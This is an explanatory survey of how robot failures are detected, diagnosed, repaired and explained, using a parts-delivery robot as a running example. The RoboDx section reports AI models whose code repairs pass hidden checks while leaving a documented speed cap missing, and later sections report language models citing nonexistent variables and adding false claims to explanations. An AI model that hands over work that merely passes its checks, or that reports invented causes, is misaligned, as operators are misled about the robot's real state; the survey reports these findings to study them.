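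Liu and colleagues' detector, ReAP, tries to judge a movement before the robot makes it. One network scores the current camera image. Another takes the image and the proposed action chunk, predicts the first network's representation of the scene after the movement, and scores that too. ReAP raises an alarm if either score is too high. When the researchers replaced the proposed chunk with one from another run of the same task, the second network's balanced accuracy fell from 76% to 67%, so it evidently uses the action. On the three real tasks mentioned above, ReAP matched or beat SAFE and FIPER, with 71%, 90% and 80%.

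Catching a failure in time is much harder than catching it at all. Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms that came no later than the failure. They averaged the share of failures caught over all alarm thresholds that flag up to 40% of successful runs. On familiar tasks with a real robot, the detector VLA-TuG caught 48% of failures in time. On unseen tasks, it caught 26% and another detector, SAFE, caught 25%, while random alarms would have caught at most about 20%. In simulation, VLA-TuG caught 39% and SAFE 30% on a completely new skill. A factory that gives its robot a new job should therefore not count on timely warnings until it has recorded runs of that job.

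Some failures never show in the robot's movements. If the parts robot smoothly delivers the wrong bracket, a detector may find nothing hesitant or unfamiliar. In *I-FailSense*, Grislain, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to spot mismatches between the instruction and images from a run, such as a block turning right when it should have turned left. The model was correct in 90% of simulated cases, where guessing would give about 50%, and in 74% of real ones. It judges finished runs, so it could check the parts robot's tray before the robot reports the delivery as complete.

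### Why most alarms can be false

Researchers usually test failure detectors on sets of runs in which a large share fail. A robot in everyday use should fail much less often, so a larger share of the detector's alarms will be false, even if its error rates stay the same.

Suppose the parts robot makes 1,000 deliveries and 2% of them fail. A detector that catches 80% of failures raises 16 true alarms. If it also flags 5% of the 980 good deliveries, it raises 49 false ones. Only 16 of the 65 alarms, or about 25%, are real. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula:

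*P*(failure | alarm) = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of good runs that it flags. The same detector looks very different on robots of different reliability:

| Failures in 1,000 runs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
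| 5 | 4 | 50 | 7% |

As the robot becomes more reliable, a larger share of the alarms are false, even if the detector hasn't changed. With FIPER's 91% detection rate and 35% false alarm rate, a robot that fails 2% of the time would produce 18 true alarms and 343 false ones in 1,000 runs. To make at least half of the alarms real in the original example, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms to 1.6% of good runs, which would probably make the detector miss more failures.

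A second check can reduce the number of false alarms that reach the operator. If the parts robot measures the gap between its fingers after every alarm, and this rules out 47 of the 49 false alarms and confirms the 16 real ones, the operator gets 18 alarms in 50 hours of work instead of 65. But if measuring the gap identifies every failure this clearly, the robot could do it after every grasp and wouldn't need the learned detector. The detector is worth having for failures that no simple rule covers, or when it warns early enough to save the part.

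### What the robot should do

Since most alarms may be false, the first response should be cheap and easy to undo. It also depends on what the robot is doing at the time:

| When the alarm comes | First response | If the problem remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching into the bin | Pause, lift the arm and take a new picture | Try once more, then call the operator |
| Just after the grasp | Measure the gap | Open the gripper over the bin and try again |
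| Driving | Slow down and measure the gap | Stop at the side of the aisle and call the operator |
| Placing the part | Hold still with the gripper closed | Call the operator |

A false alarm then delays the robot by a couple of seconds instead of making the operator walk across the building. The limit on retries matters because a robot with a bent finger could otherwise keep trying all night. An operator who has to deal with all 65 alarms in person will soon learn to press "continue" without looking, even for the 16 that are real.

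These responses belong to the task layer, and none of them replaces a safety-rated stop. A detector that misses one failure in five is useful for preventing damage to brackets, but it isn't reliable enough to protect an operator's hands.

There is less evidence about responses to alarms than about the alarms themselves. Liu and colleagues recorded ReAP's alarms on the real robot without acting on them. Podolinsky and colleagues show a robot that pauses when it is about to miss a toy mushroom, gets a nudge in the right direction and picks the mushroom up. This example shows that an alarm can come early enough to help, but the researchers did not measure how often such corrections work or how often they spoil a run that would have succeeded.

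### Why an alarm names no cause

SAFE reduces thousands of activations to one number. Dust on the lens, a nudged bin or an unfamiliar bracket could each push that number over the threshold and trigger the same alarm. FIPER's two scores give the technician slightly more information, because the technician can check whether the images became unfamiliar before the policy's actions became uncertain. But the lamp, the lens or the part may still be the cause of an unfamiliar image.

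VLA-TuG also predicts the type of failure, from a list of ten that includes a failed grasp and a lack of progress. The researchers suggest using its three most likely types to decide whether the robot should stop, retry or call for help. On a real robot and familiar tasks, its top prediction was far more accurate than always naming the most common type. On unseen tasks, it was only 8% more accurate than that baseline in relative terms.

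Even a correct failure type does not identify the fault, since "failed grasp" could result from either a dirty lens or worn finger pads. A readable rule such as "gap 0 mm" also describes only a symptom. The time of an alarm can mislead too. If the score crosses the threshold while the robot is in the aisle, the technician may check the drive first, although the part began to slip because the gripper had caught it by one corner in the store.

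## Finding the cause of a failure and checking the repair

A technician who finds the parts robot with an empty gripper could wipe the lens, send the robot out again and see what happens. If the next delivery succeeds, this proves very little, because most deliveries succeed anyway. A more careful search takes longer but gives the technician a reason to believe in the repair:

1. Make the robot safe. Lock out the power before reaching into it, or use manual mode if a test needs power.
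2. Preserve the record. Save the last ten minutes of data, and photograph the gripper, the bin and the lens before anybody touches them.
3. State the symptom as a difference between what should have happened and what did, such as "Gap 0 mm after the grasp at 02:14, expected 12 mm".
4. List the causes that could produce it, including causes outside the robot and pairs of faults.
5. Choose the test that best separates these causes for what it costs. Repeat until one cause remains or no test is worth its cost.
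6. Repair the fault.
7. Verify the repair under the conditions in which the robot failed, and check any protective code that should have caught the failure.

The first two steps can conflict because cutting the power erases anything stored only in the robot's working memory. Safety comes first, so some evidence may be lost.

The third step is easy to get wrong because a guess about the cause can sound like a symptom. For example, "The robot dropped the part" assumes that the gripper was holding the part, and a technician who starts from that description may never check whether it was.

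### Deriving the causes from a model

Experienced technicians list causes from memory, which works until a robot fails in a new way. Model-based diagnosis instead derives the possible causes from a description of how each component should behave. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, de Kleer and Williams (1987) presented a program that does this, and demonstrated it on a small circuit with three multipliers and two adders:

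| Component | What it should compute |
|---|---|
| Multiplier M1 | X = 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Multiplier M2 | Y = 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Multiplier M3 | Z = 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Adder A1 | F = X + Y = 12 |
| Adder A2 | G = Y + Z = 12 |

The measured outputs are F = 10 and G = 12. F would be 12 if M1, M2 and A1 all worked, so at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set of components a conflict.

There is a second conflict, although G has the right value. If M1 and A1 work, Y must be 4 for F to be 10. If M3 and A2 also work, G should be 10. G is 12, so at least one of M1, M3, A1 and A2 is faulty.

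A candidate is a set of faulty components that includes at least one member of every conflict. The smallest candidates here are A1 alone, M1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2. A fault in M2 alone is not enough, because it would have made G wrong too.

The prediction of a 12 mm gap for the parts robot assumes that the bin contains a part, the camera sees it, the software computes its position correctly, the arm goes there and the fingers close around it. If the gap is 0 mm, at least one of these assumptions is false. Suppose the technician then types in the position of a bracket on the bench, and the robot picks it up. The arm and gripper are probably fine, which leaves the bin, the camera and the software.

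The engineer only has to describe correct behaviour, not every way a component can break. But the 1987 program assumed that a component behaves the same way at every measurement, which excludes intermittent faults, such as a loose cable that fails once an hour. *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting* (Hamscher and Davis, 1987) identified the unsolved problems as diagnosing devices that change over time, are complicated, or fail in ways the program does not consider, and all three usually apply to a robot. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu) later extended the method to intermittent faults and to systems such as manufacturing lines, where several components act on the same object.

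### Which test to do first

Suppose four equally likely causes remain for the missed grasp, and the technician can do either of two tests (the causes, times and probabilities are illustrative):

| Possible cause | Put a bracket at a measured spot and compare the position the software reports | Wipe the lens and repeat the grasp |
|---|---|---|
| Dust on the lens | Wrong position | Grasp succeeds |
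| Camera knocked out of line | Wrong position | Grasp misses |
| Arm joint out of calibration | Right position | Grasp misses |
| Bent finger | Right position | Grasp misses |

Expected information gain is the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty, on average over its possible results. Uncertainty here is the same entropy that the failure detector FIPER calculates for a robot's possible movements, but *p* is now the probability of each cause, and logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits:

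gain = entropy before the test − average entropy after the test

With four equally likely causes, the entropy is 2 bits. The position test splits them two and two, so 1 bit remains whatever the result, and the gain is 1 bit. Wiping the lens separates one cause from the other three. One time in four, the grasp then succeeds and no uncertainty remains. Otherwise three causes are left, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. On average 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

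This makes the position test better if both tests take the same effort, as de Kleer and Williams assumed. If the position test takes four minutes and the wipe takes one, the wipe gains 0.81 bits per minute and the position test 0.25, so the technician should wipe first. The wipe would be better even at equal effort if dust were 70% likely and the other causes 10% each, because it would gain 0.88 bits and the position test only 0.72. Wiping also destroys evidence, so the technician should photograph the lens beforehand.

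Sometimes the robot can do the test itself. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes software that chooses the robot's next movement based on how well it should reveal a sensing fault and distinguish it from others. For example, the parts robot could look at the same bracket from two sides. A speck of dust on the lens would stay in the same place in the picture while the bracket moved.

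A test can take much more time and work than the measurement itself. In *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, Hwang and Won (2026) simulated two-stage devices in which a program could test the second stage only after getting the first to work. When they counted resetting and preparing the device as part of the test, testing was sometimes no longer worthwhile on a single task. The same problem arises with a fault that appears only after half an hour of driving, because each test requires that drive. Hwang and Won also point out that a test has no value if the same action would be best whatever the result. A technician who would replace the whole camera unit for either a scratched lens or a bent mount doesn't need to find out which it is.

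### Stopping too early

De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis can stop when one candidate reaches a probability of about 90%, or higher if a mistake would have serious consequences. One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. In the circuit above, they made M2's output 2 too low and A2's output 2 too high, so the errors cancelled out at G.

After measuring F, G and X, the program put the probability of a fault in A1 at 94%, although A1 was working. A technician who stopped there would have replaced a good component. The fourth measurement showed that M2 had to be faulty, and the fifth raised the probability of the correct pair of faults to 97%.

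The program had assigned each component an independent 1% chance of failure, so any pair of faults started with a very low probability. This assumption is reasonable for a circuit that used to work, but less so for robot software, where an engineer may have made several mistakes in one update, and some of them may have no effect until another appears.

### RoboDx and the missing speed cap

*ROBODX* (Dan, 2026) tests how AI models deal with such pairs. It takes correct navigation software for a simulated two-wheeled robot, injects one or more known faults, and then has an AI model try to repair the code.

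In the main example, the first fault lowers the heading gain from 2.0 to 0.2. This gain determines how hard the robot steers back towards its route, so the robot turns sluggishly and misses waypoints. The second fault deletes a cap on the speed command. The software normally limits this command to the robot's maximum speed, then reduces it while the robot is pointing away from its target.

Suppose the maximum speed is 0.6 m/s, a distant waypoint leads to a command of 3 m/s, and the code reduces the command to a third during a turn (the 3 m/s and the reduction are illustrative). The cap lowers the command to 0.6 m/s, and the reduction then lowers it to 0.2 m/s. Without the cap, the reduction lowers the command only to 1 m/s. A later line limits that to 0.6 m/s, so the robot takes the turn at full speed.

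A hidden program checks each repair with unit tests and 21 simulated missions that the AI model never sees. It also checks that the robot's path keeps its shape when the whole world is shifted and rotated. The faults affected the missions as follows:

| Faults in the software | Missions failed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Low heading gain | 6 |
| Missing speed cap | 0 |
| Both | 16 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 restored the gain and left the cap out. The repair passed every check because a robot that turns quickly does not need the cap on any of these missions.

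Dan analysed 94 tasks, 50 of which had two faults, each introduced by an injected edit. On 49 of those 50 tasks, Opus produced a repair that passed every check, but only 17 of these repairs removed both edits. Each of the other 32 left in place an edit that caused no failure on its own.

The figure of 17 understates Opus's performance, because 18 of the 32 leftover edits were configuration constants whose correct values were not in the documentation. When the documentation gave the correct form of these quiet faults, Opus removed both edits in 14 of 19 repairs. The instructions also asked for minimal fixes. Without that request, Opus removed both edits in 24 of 50 repairs, but all the additional successes came from changing a constant to another value that was not the original.

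GPT 6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 removed both edits in about half of their repairs, partly because they changed such constants more often. Counting only repairs that restored the original code, Opus did slightly better, with 14 compared with 11 and 10 for the other two.

Leaving out the speed cap is harder to excuse, because the documentation stated the rated speed that the cap enforces. Across ten runs with five models, 38 repairs passed every check on tasks with this fault, and all 38 left the cap out.

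### Testing code that is normally idle

A lot of the code that protects a robot does nothing until something else goes wrong. If the technician fits new finger pads and the parts robot stops dropping parts, even 1,000 perfect deliveries will not show whether it would notice a dropped part in the aisle. The technician has to cause the problem on purpose:

| Code to check | How to trigger it | What should happen |
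|---|---|---|
| "Part held?" during the drive | Pull the part out of the gripper with a long string | The robot stops in the aisle |
| Time limit on the drive | Park a trolley across the aisle | The robot gives up after 40 seconds |
| Limit on retries | Empty the bin | The robot stops after two tries |
| Discarding of old commands | Restart the task layer while the arm is reaching | The arm stays still until the robot has taken a new picture |

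These tests cover only the protections that someone remembers. Comparing the software with the last version known to work would have exposed the missing speed cap immediately, however the robot behaved. With a simulator, an engineer can also put the known fault back into both the repaired software and that older version. In Dan's example, the older version fails six missions with the low gain restored. If the repaired version fails 16 with the same gain, it still contains a second fault.

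The checks can have gaps. Dan added wrong edits to correct repairs, and the checking program accepted 132 of them. Nearly all were harmless, but two made the robot spin on the spot when it reached its goal. The program missed the spinning because it used only forward speed to check whether the robot had stopped, though a person watching the robot would have noticed at once.

### How many successful runs show that a repair worked?

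The arithmetic is the same as in a reliability test. If the parts robot was missing 2% of its grasps, about 150 successful deliveries in a row would show with 95% confidence that the repair made a difference.

Reproducing the failure before repairing it makes the repair much quicker to check. Suppose the robot misses eight grasps out of ten when low sun hits the lens. After the repair, three successful grasps in a row in the same light would be good evidence that it worked, because an unrepaired robot would have less than a 1% chance of achieving them. If the replaced part is easy to swap, such as a finger pad, the technician can also put the old one back and see whether the failure returns. If it doesn't, the pad was probably not the cause.

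### Predicting what each cause would look like

In a second set of tests, Dan hid the code and asked the models to name the cause from a list. For the example with the low gain and the missing cap, the list had 12 entries, including the correct pair. The model had a budget of 12 to spend on measurements, and Opus spent it all:

| Measurement | Cost | Result | What Opus concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
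| Cut the network link during a mission | 2 | The robot stopped | The safety stop is probably fine |
| Drive along an arc on a test bench | 3 | The software's estimate matched the real motion | The motion estimate is probably fine |
| Watch the stream of speed commands | 1 | None were lost | Nothing ruled out |
| Drive a long straight | 2 | The top speed was 0.6 m/s, the rated limit | The speed cap is probably not missing |
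| Drive a mission given in rotated coordinates | 2 | The robot circled nearly four times and did not finish | The heading gain is low |
| Read two status reports | 2 | Internal values | Not used |

Opus named the low gain as the only cause, with 50% confidence. Its mistake was in the fourth measurement, which could not show whether the cap was present. The later line in the code holds the top speed to 0.6 m/s either way, so the information gain was zero. The fifth measurement ruled out Opus's answer, because a robot with only the low gain would have finished that mission.

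Opus named the cause on 32 of the 44 tasks with one fault, but named both faults on only 10 of the 50 tasks with two. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, the measurements it had taken already ruled out everything except the correct answer. A simple program that chose measurements at random, but had the simulator's results for every possible cause, named both faults on 47 of the 50 two-fault tasks.

Dan then gave four models identical measurements, so none had to choose what to measure. Opus, GPT 6.1, Sonnet and Claude Haiku 5.5 named the cause on 27 to 38 of the 94 tasks. When they also received the simulator's output for every hypothesis, they were right on 89 to 94. That output reduces the task to matching, and a plain text comparison gets all 94 right. Having the models write their own predictions first did not detectably improve their results, probably because only 14% to 18% of the predictions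 were close to the simulator's output.

The models are probably better at diagnosing pairs of faults than the results suggest, because the instructions never mentioned that a cause could consist of two faults. A simulator would also help less in a factory than the results suggest. Dan's simulated robot has no arm or camera, and its measurements match the correct hypothesis exactly, whereas a simulator of the parts robot would only approximate the friction between a finger pad and a bracket.

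Still, technicians can use the same method without AI. Before running a test, they should write down the result each possible cause would produce, as in the table for the missed grasp. If two causes would produce the same result, technicians cannot use that test to tell them apart, even if the result seems to point to one of them.

### When a diagnosis changes the repair

In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) simulated a robot that unlocks a cabinet with two arms. One arm turns a key, which springs back when released, and the other pushes the door. The door opens only if the push is strong enough while the key is turned. The force needed varies between attempts, and no sensor measures it.

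In 386 of the 758 attempts, both arms made the right movements but the door stayed shut. In 133 of these, one arm was late. In 134, the push was too weak, and in 119, both were true. The researchers replayed each attempt with different corrections, allowing two tries:

| Approach | Repaired on the first try | Repaired within two tries | Attempts with a harder push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one cause and correct it | 206 | 211 | 261 |
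| Correct the apparent cause, then both if that fails | 200 | 297 | 323 |
| Correct the true cause, known in advance | 289 | 297 | 312 |
| Correct both every time, with no diagnosis | 297 | 297 | 386 |

Naming a single cause did badly because it repaired only three of the 119 failures that had two causes. Applying both corrections after the first try failed repaired as many failures as knowing the true cause did, but it needed a second try more often.

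In the last row, correcting everything at once repaired the same number of failures on the first try. Even a perfect diagnosis only avoided 74 unnecessary hard pushes in this experiment. That benefit matters if a hard push might do harm, such as breaking the door, but otherwise the diagnosis makes no difference.

A technician can reason the same way. Wiping the lens and tightening the camera mount take two minutes together, so it makes sense to do both. Replacing an arm joint takes a day, so it makes sense to check first whether the joint is at fault. But if the technician corrects everything, nobody learns which fault caused the failure, and that matters if the same failure turns up on 30 other robots.

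The study also shows how a sensor in the wrong place can lead to the wrong repair. When the arm with the key was late, the other arm pushed exactly as usual, so readings from its force sensor could not be used to tell a late arm from a weak push. A robot relying on that sensor would push harder, which would not help. The joint positions of both arms together showed almost perfectly whether an arm was late.

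### What images leave out

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) measured how much each sensor's data reveals about the cause of a failure. They simulated thousands of failures with known causes and trained small programs to identify the cause from one kind of data at a time.

When an object slipped out of the gripper, the cause was a weak grip, a heavy object or a slippery surface. A program using force and gripper data identified the cause 99% of the time. The best of several programs using images was right 55% of the time, compared with 35% for always naming the most common cause. When the robot could not find an object, images were enough to identify the cause 91% of the time, because they can show that an object is hidden or that the light is dim.

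A program that used images to diagnose why a robot had failed to place an object in a container appeared to be 99.8% accurate. One of the possible causes was that the container had moved, and the program had learned where in the picture the container usually was. Its accuracy fell to 60.5% with camera angles it had not seen in training. Anyone who buys a diagnostic tool should therefore test it on a robot whose camera is mounted slightly differently.

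Pathak and Krishna acknowledge that they built part of this contrast into the simulation, whose images do not show weight, friction or grip force. Video from a real camera might show the arm sagging under a heavy object. Even so, a technician who has only video of a slipped part should look for the force data before guessing at the cause.

### Act, read a sensor or ask a person

After a failure, a robot can try the repair that fits its own diagnosis, or ask a person first. Pathak and Krishna give a correct repair a cost of 1, a question 3, and a wrong repair 10 on top of the correct one that has to follow. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and is wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability *p*, the expected costs are

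acting: 11 − 10*p*

asking: 6 − 1.5*p*

Acting and asking have the same expected loss at *p* ≈ 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking. At 80%, it should act, because the losses are 3.0 and 4.8. If a question added 6 to the loss instead of 3, because the operator is at the far end of the building, the threshold for acting would drop to 0.24. Reading another of the robot's own sensors adds 0.5, and is often better than acting or asking when that sensor can provide the answer.

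None of the six open vision-language models identified the cause from images of a slipped object more accurately than always naming the most common cause would. None adjusted how often it asked questions as the penalty for asking required. One model reported a confidence of 50 for every slipped object, and another reported 100. When the researchers added the force data as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always naming the most common cause, but the best was right only 54% of the time.

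These models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Whichever model a factory uses, the engineers should measure *p* by staging failures before the robot goes into service, rather than rely on the model's stated confidence.

Asking the person raised accuracy to between 70% and 81% for the models in which the researchers could measure the effect, close to the person's own 80%. The improvement depended on the person using the same words as the robot's list of causes. When the person instead described what happened, such as the object sliding out of the fingers, one model's accuracy fell from 79% to 54%. A screen that lets the operator pick from the robot's list would avoid this problem.

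### Assistants that search the logs

*ROS Help Desk* (Katuwandeniya and Widhanapathirana, 2025) describes an assistant for robots that run on ROS. One program checks the log messages for errors, and another checks the camera and laser scanner for problems such as missing frames or blank images. When either finds a problem, a language model investigates. It can run diagnostic commands, read the robot's code and look up earlier errors and their fixes. It also adapts its explanations to the user's experience.

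The researchers tested ROS Help Desk on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with seven kinds of fault: dropped, delayed or corrupted data from the laser scanner or the camera, and a crashed node. It detected all seven, while ROSA, the assistant it builds on, identified only two even when asked directly. The result is less impressive because ROS Help Desk's monitoring programs look for just these kinds of fault.

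The reports that followed named the type of fault 89% of the time, but scored only 18% for identifying the true cause. The true cause was a program the researchers had added to corrupt the data, so the 18% may not apply to ordinary faults. Still, a fault type such as "Laser data arrives late" is only a symptom, like a runtime monitor's alarm, and could come from a cable, a network switch or an overloaded computer. There is little evidence that people find the assistant useful, since only three ROS users rated it, at four out of five on average.

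The assistant saves successful fixes in its database. If an intermittent fault happens to disappear after somebody restarts the robot, the assistant may record the restart as the fix. A factory should let the assistant save a fix only after somebody has verified the repair.

Newer models do better with video. *F4R* (2026) had GPT-5.5 diagnose 80 recordings of robots working at a table, and counted an answer as correct only if both the first failed step and its cause matched labels written by people. The model got 69 right on the first attempt and 74 after a second. The remaining six involved slight shifts of the camera or changes in lighting, which are common reasons for a robot to fail after somebody has cleaned around it. Because people wrote the labels, the test cannot show whether the model finds causes that people miss.

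A factory's statistics can also overstate the causes that are easy to find. *Mind2Act World* (2026) first applies fixed rules to the records of failed simulated runs, then uses a language model and, if necessary, people to judge the failures that the rules cannot settle. The rules settled between 22% and 38% of the failures, depending on which system controlled the robot. For one vision-language-action model (VLA), reasoning or memory errors, such as misremembering an item, made up 45% of the failures that the rules settled but 28% of all failures. The share was higher among the settled failures because a misremembered item is easier to see in the records than a motor fault is in video. A factory that counts only solved cases may therefore spend its money on the faults that its logs record well.

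### When "cause not identifiable" is the right answer

Two causes are indistinguishable if they would give the same result in every test that is still possible. In the cabinet experiment, Bonin and colleagues calculated that when the arm with the key was late, the robot's sensor readings could not show whether the push had also been too weak. The best possible method would do no better than a coin toss, because the answer depended on a force that no sensor measured. Naming a single cause would have been a guess, and the robot did better by correcting the timing first and then both the timing and the push.

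The parts robot is in a similar position if the cleaner has swept up the bracket, the ring buffer has overwritten the gap readings and nobody can reproduce the failure. The part may have slipped out in the aisle, or the gripper may never have held it. The technician should write down both possibilities and the evidence that would have shown which one happened, for example "No gap readings from the drive. Record them from now on."

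If no measurement can distinguish the true cause of a failure from certain other causes, RoboDx accepts only the full set of those causes, including the true one, as the correct answer. It marks an answer that names just one of them as wrong, even if that one is the true cause.

A technician should not conclude that the cause of a failure cannot be determined while a useful test remains. Someone who has seen only the video of a slipped part cannot tell whether the grip was weak or the object was heavy, but could probably tell from the force data. If the technician decides that a test is not worth running, they should record the cause as "not investigated" rather than "undetermined", so that somebody can return to it if the failure recurs.

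AI models are not yet reliable at judging which case applies. Pathak and Krishna gave their models the option "cannot be determined", and one model chose it for every slipped object when it was last in the list, but only 3% to 6% of the time when it was first. An assistant that gives this answer should have to list the remaining causes and the result each would produce in every available test, so that a technician can check whether the results really are the same.

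A technician who can't identify the cause of a failure still has to decide what to do with the robot. If the repairs for the remaining possible causes are cheap and harmless, the technician can do all of them. If they are expensive and the failure only means replacing a bracket now and then, the robot can go back to work with more detailed recording. But if one of the possible causes could injure someone, such as a brake that may have released late, the robot should stay locked out until the technician has ruled that cause out or replaced the brake.

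## Answering operators' questions about why the robot acted

An operator usually wants to know what made the parts robot's software choose an action, such as reaching into the bin twice. The answer is often in the robot's record, so finding it is usually quicker than tracing a faulty component, where a technician may need an hour of tests to find out why the robot missed a grasp.

Operators may also ask why something did not happen ("Why didn't you drive to the bench?") or what would happen in another situation ("What if I move the bin?"). *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) sorts such questions by the causal reasoning they need. Noticing that missed grasps tend to happen in bright sunlight takes only statistics. Predicting the effect of moving the bin takes a model of what that action changes. To explain why the robot did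 one thing instead of another, the software has to start from what happened, change one detail and work out what would have followed.

The result is a counterfactual explanation. For the second reach, it might be: "The robot tried again because the gap between its fingers was 0 mm. If the gap had been 12 mm, it would have driven to the bench."

### Searching a behaviour tree for reasons

Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, describe software that produces such explanations for a robot with a behaviour tree. It needs each question in the form "Why A and not B?", where A happened, B did not, and both concern the same thing. For the second reach, A is that "Second try" ran and B is that it did not. The method then has six steps:

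1. While the robot works, record the result of every node that runs and every change in the values the nodes use, such as the gap between the fingers.
2. Build a causal model from the tree. This is a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Every node gets one variable for whether it ran and another for its result, and action nodes get a third for the action they chose. In a sequence, for example, an arrow runs from the result of each step to whether the next step runs.
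3. Add what the tree does not show. An engineer has to list which values each node reads and changes, and how those values affect one another.
4. Load the recorded values for the moment in question.
5. Take a variable that could have affected A, give it a different value, and cut the arrows leading into it so that nothing changes it back. Recalculate everything that depends on it. If the result is B, the variable's real value is a reason for A. Repeat this for every such variable and every value it could have had.
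6. If no single change leads to B, try two changes at once, then three, up to a limit. Report every explanation with the smallest number of changes.

The software recalculates a node's result by running the node's real code with the changed inputs, so the explanation depends on what the code does, not on what its name suggests.

### Why the robot reached into the bin twice

The second try started after "Part held?" had measured a gap of 0 mm. These are some of the changes the search would test:

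| Change | What follows in the model | Is the real value a reason? |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is 12 mm | "Part held?" succeeds and the second try never starts | Yes |
| "First try" succeeds | The second try never starts | Yes |
| "Grasp part" fails | "First try" fails anyway and the second try starts | No |
| "Grasp part" is still running | The second try does not start in this tick | Yes, but it helps nobody |

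The first row gives the operator a useful answer. The last row meets the formal definition too, but an operator gains nothing from hearing that the robot tried again because it had finished closing its gripper. An engineer could limit the screen to reasons that refer to a measurement.

The answer can change with the question. An operator might ask why the robot did not drive to the bench. Making "First try" succeed would not be enough to make it drive there. "Carry part" would then start, but its own check would stop the drive because the gap would still be 0 mm. Changing the gap to 12 mm would satisfy both checks, so the gap is still a reason the robot did not drive.

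The method is most revealing when a rule is wrong. Suppose the code behind "Part held?" only checks whether the gripper has closed. The robot leaves the store without a part, and the operator asks why. Changing the gap makes no difference because the code never reads it, but changing "gripper closed" to "gripper open" keeps the robot in the store. The explanation is therefore that the robot left because its gripper had closed. This is faithful to the code and leads the technician straight to the faulty rule, whereas "because it was holding the part" would sound more sensible but be false.

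The operator can then ask why the gap was 0 mm. The search can go back through earlier ticks, but only as far as the record and the engineer's model allow. The robot did not have the part's true position, or it would have picked the part up. Somebody has to diagnose the fault from the point where the search stops.

For a "what if" question, the same model could set the value the operator proposes and calculate what follows without a search.

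Some of the method's assumptions fit the parts robot badly. It requires the same inputs to produce the same result every time, which doesn't hold when the robot handles a slippery bracket. It also covers only sequences and fallbacks that start from their first child on every tick, whereas an ordinary sequence in the parts robot's tree resumes where it left off. If the engineer forgets to list the gap among the inputs of "Part held?", no explanation will mention it.

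### A comparison with two language models

To test the explanations, Love and colleagues ran a tree twice and changed one starting value in the second run. They then asked for an explanation of the first point where the robot behaved differently. The explanation passed if it included the value they had changed.

They made 1,800 such comparisons with randomly generated trees. The change affected the robot's behaviour in 687 of them, and the explanations passed every time. They also simulated a robot that shows people a sequence of symbols to memorise, with a tree of 33 nodes and a simulated user who might be frustrated or inattentive. All 196 explanations passed, and each took 1.3 seconds or less.

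The perfect score mainly confirms that the software works as designed, because the search tries every possible change in a model that contains the simulation's own rules. A model of a real robot will contain mistakes. The test also does not penalise long answers. In the memory exercise, the software gave about ten explanations per question on average, and 37 in the worst case.

The researchers then gave the same information to two language models, phi4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters:

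| Method | Explanations that included the changed value | Runs that cited a variable that does not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | None | 0.5 s |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 s |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 s |

Some of the invented variables were near misses, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in the system.

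The comparison puts a model that may give only one reason at a disadvantage, since the search could list dozens. But only 59% of DeepSeek's single reasons and 4% of phi4's were valid causes. Both models are small and date from around early 2025. A current model would probably do much better, but a fluent answer would still not be guaranteed to match what the tree did.

### Sending the question to the right component

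A behaviour tree does not contain everything a robot does. The route, for example, comes from a planner, and the operator cannot be expected to know that. Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026), in *HEXAR*, gave each component of a household robot its own explainer and added a selector that sends every question to one of them:

| Component | How its explainer works |
|---|---|
| Task planner | A language model reads the instruction, the plan and the status of each step |
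| Navigation | A language model reads the navigation logs, with repetitive lines removed |
| Asking people for help | The counterfactual search finds what would have led to success |
| Speech | A fixed sentence reports that an utterance ran out of time |
| Pizza recommender | A program ranks the ingredients by their effect on the choice |

The selector first checks whether a step failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it picks the explainer for the component where the problem occurred. If it finds neither problem, a language model chooses an explainer based on the question. An operator can therefore ask "What happened?" without naming a component.

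The researchers staged 20 situations on a TIAGo robot, such as an obstacle in its path or a charging cable that somebody had left plugged in. With three versions of the task and three questions for each, every method had to produce 180 explanations. Three of the researchers judged them without knowing which method had produced which:

| Method | Named the true cause | Contained a false statement | Named the cause and nothing false | Average time |
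|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEXAR | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All explainers, with a language model merging their answers | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One language model reading all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

HEXAR correctly explained that the robot would not move because it was charging. The merged answer gave the same reason but wrongly added that the plan was faulty because the robot had not first gone to the kitchen to fetch the coffee. An operator who believed the added claim would have started to correct the plan.

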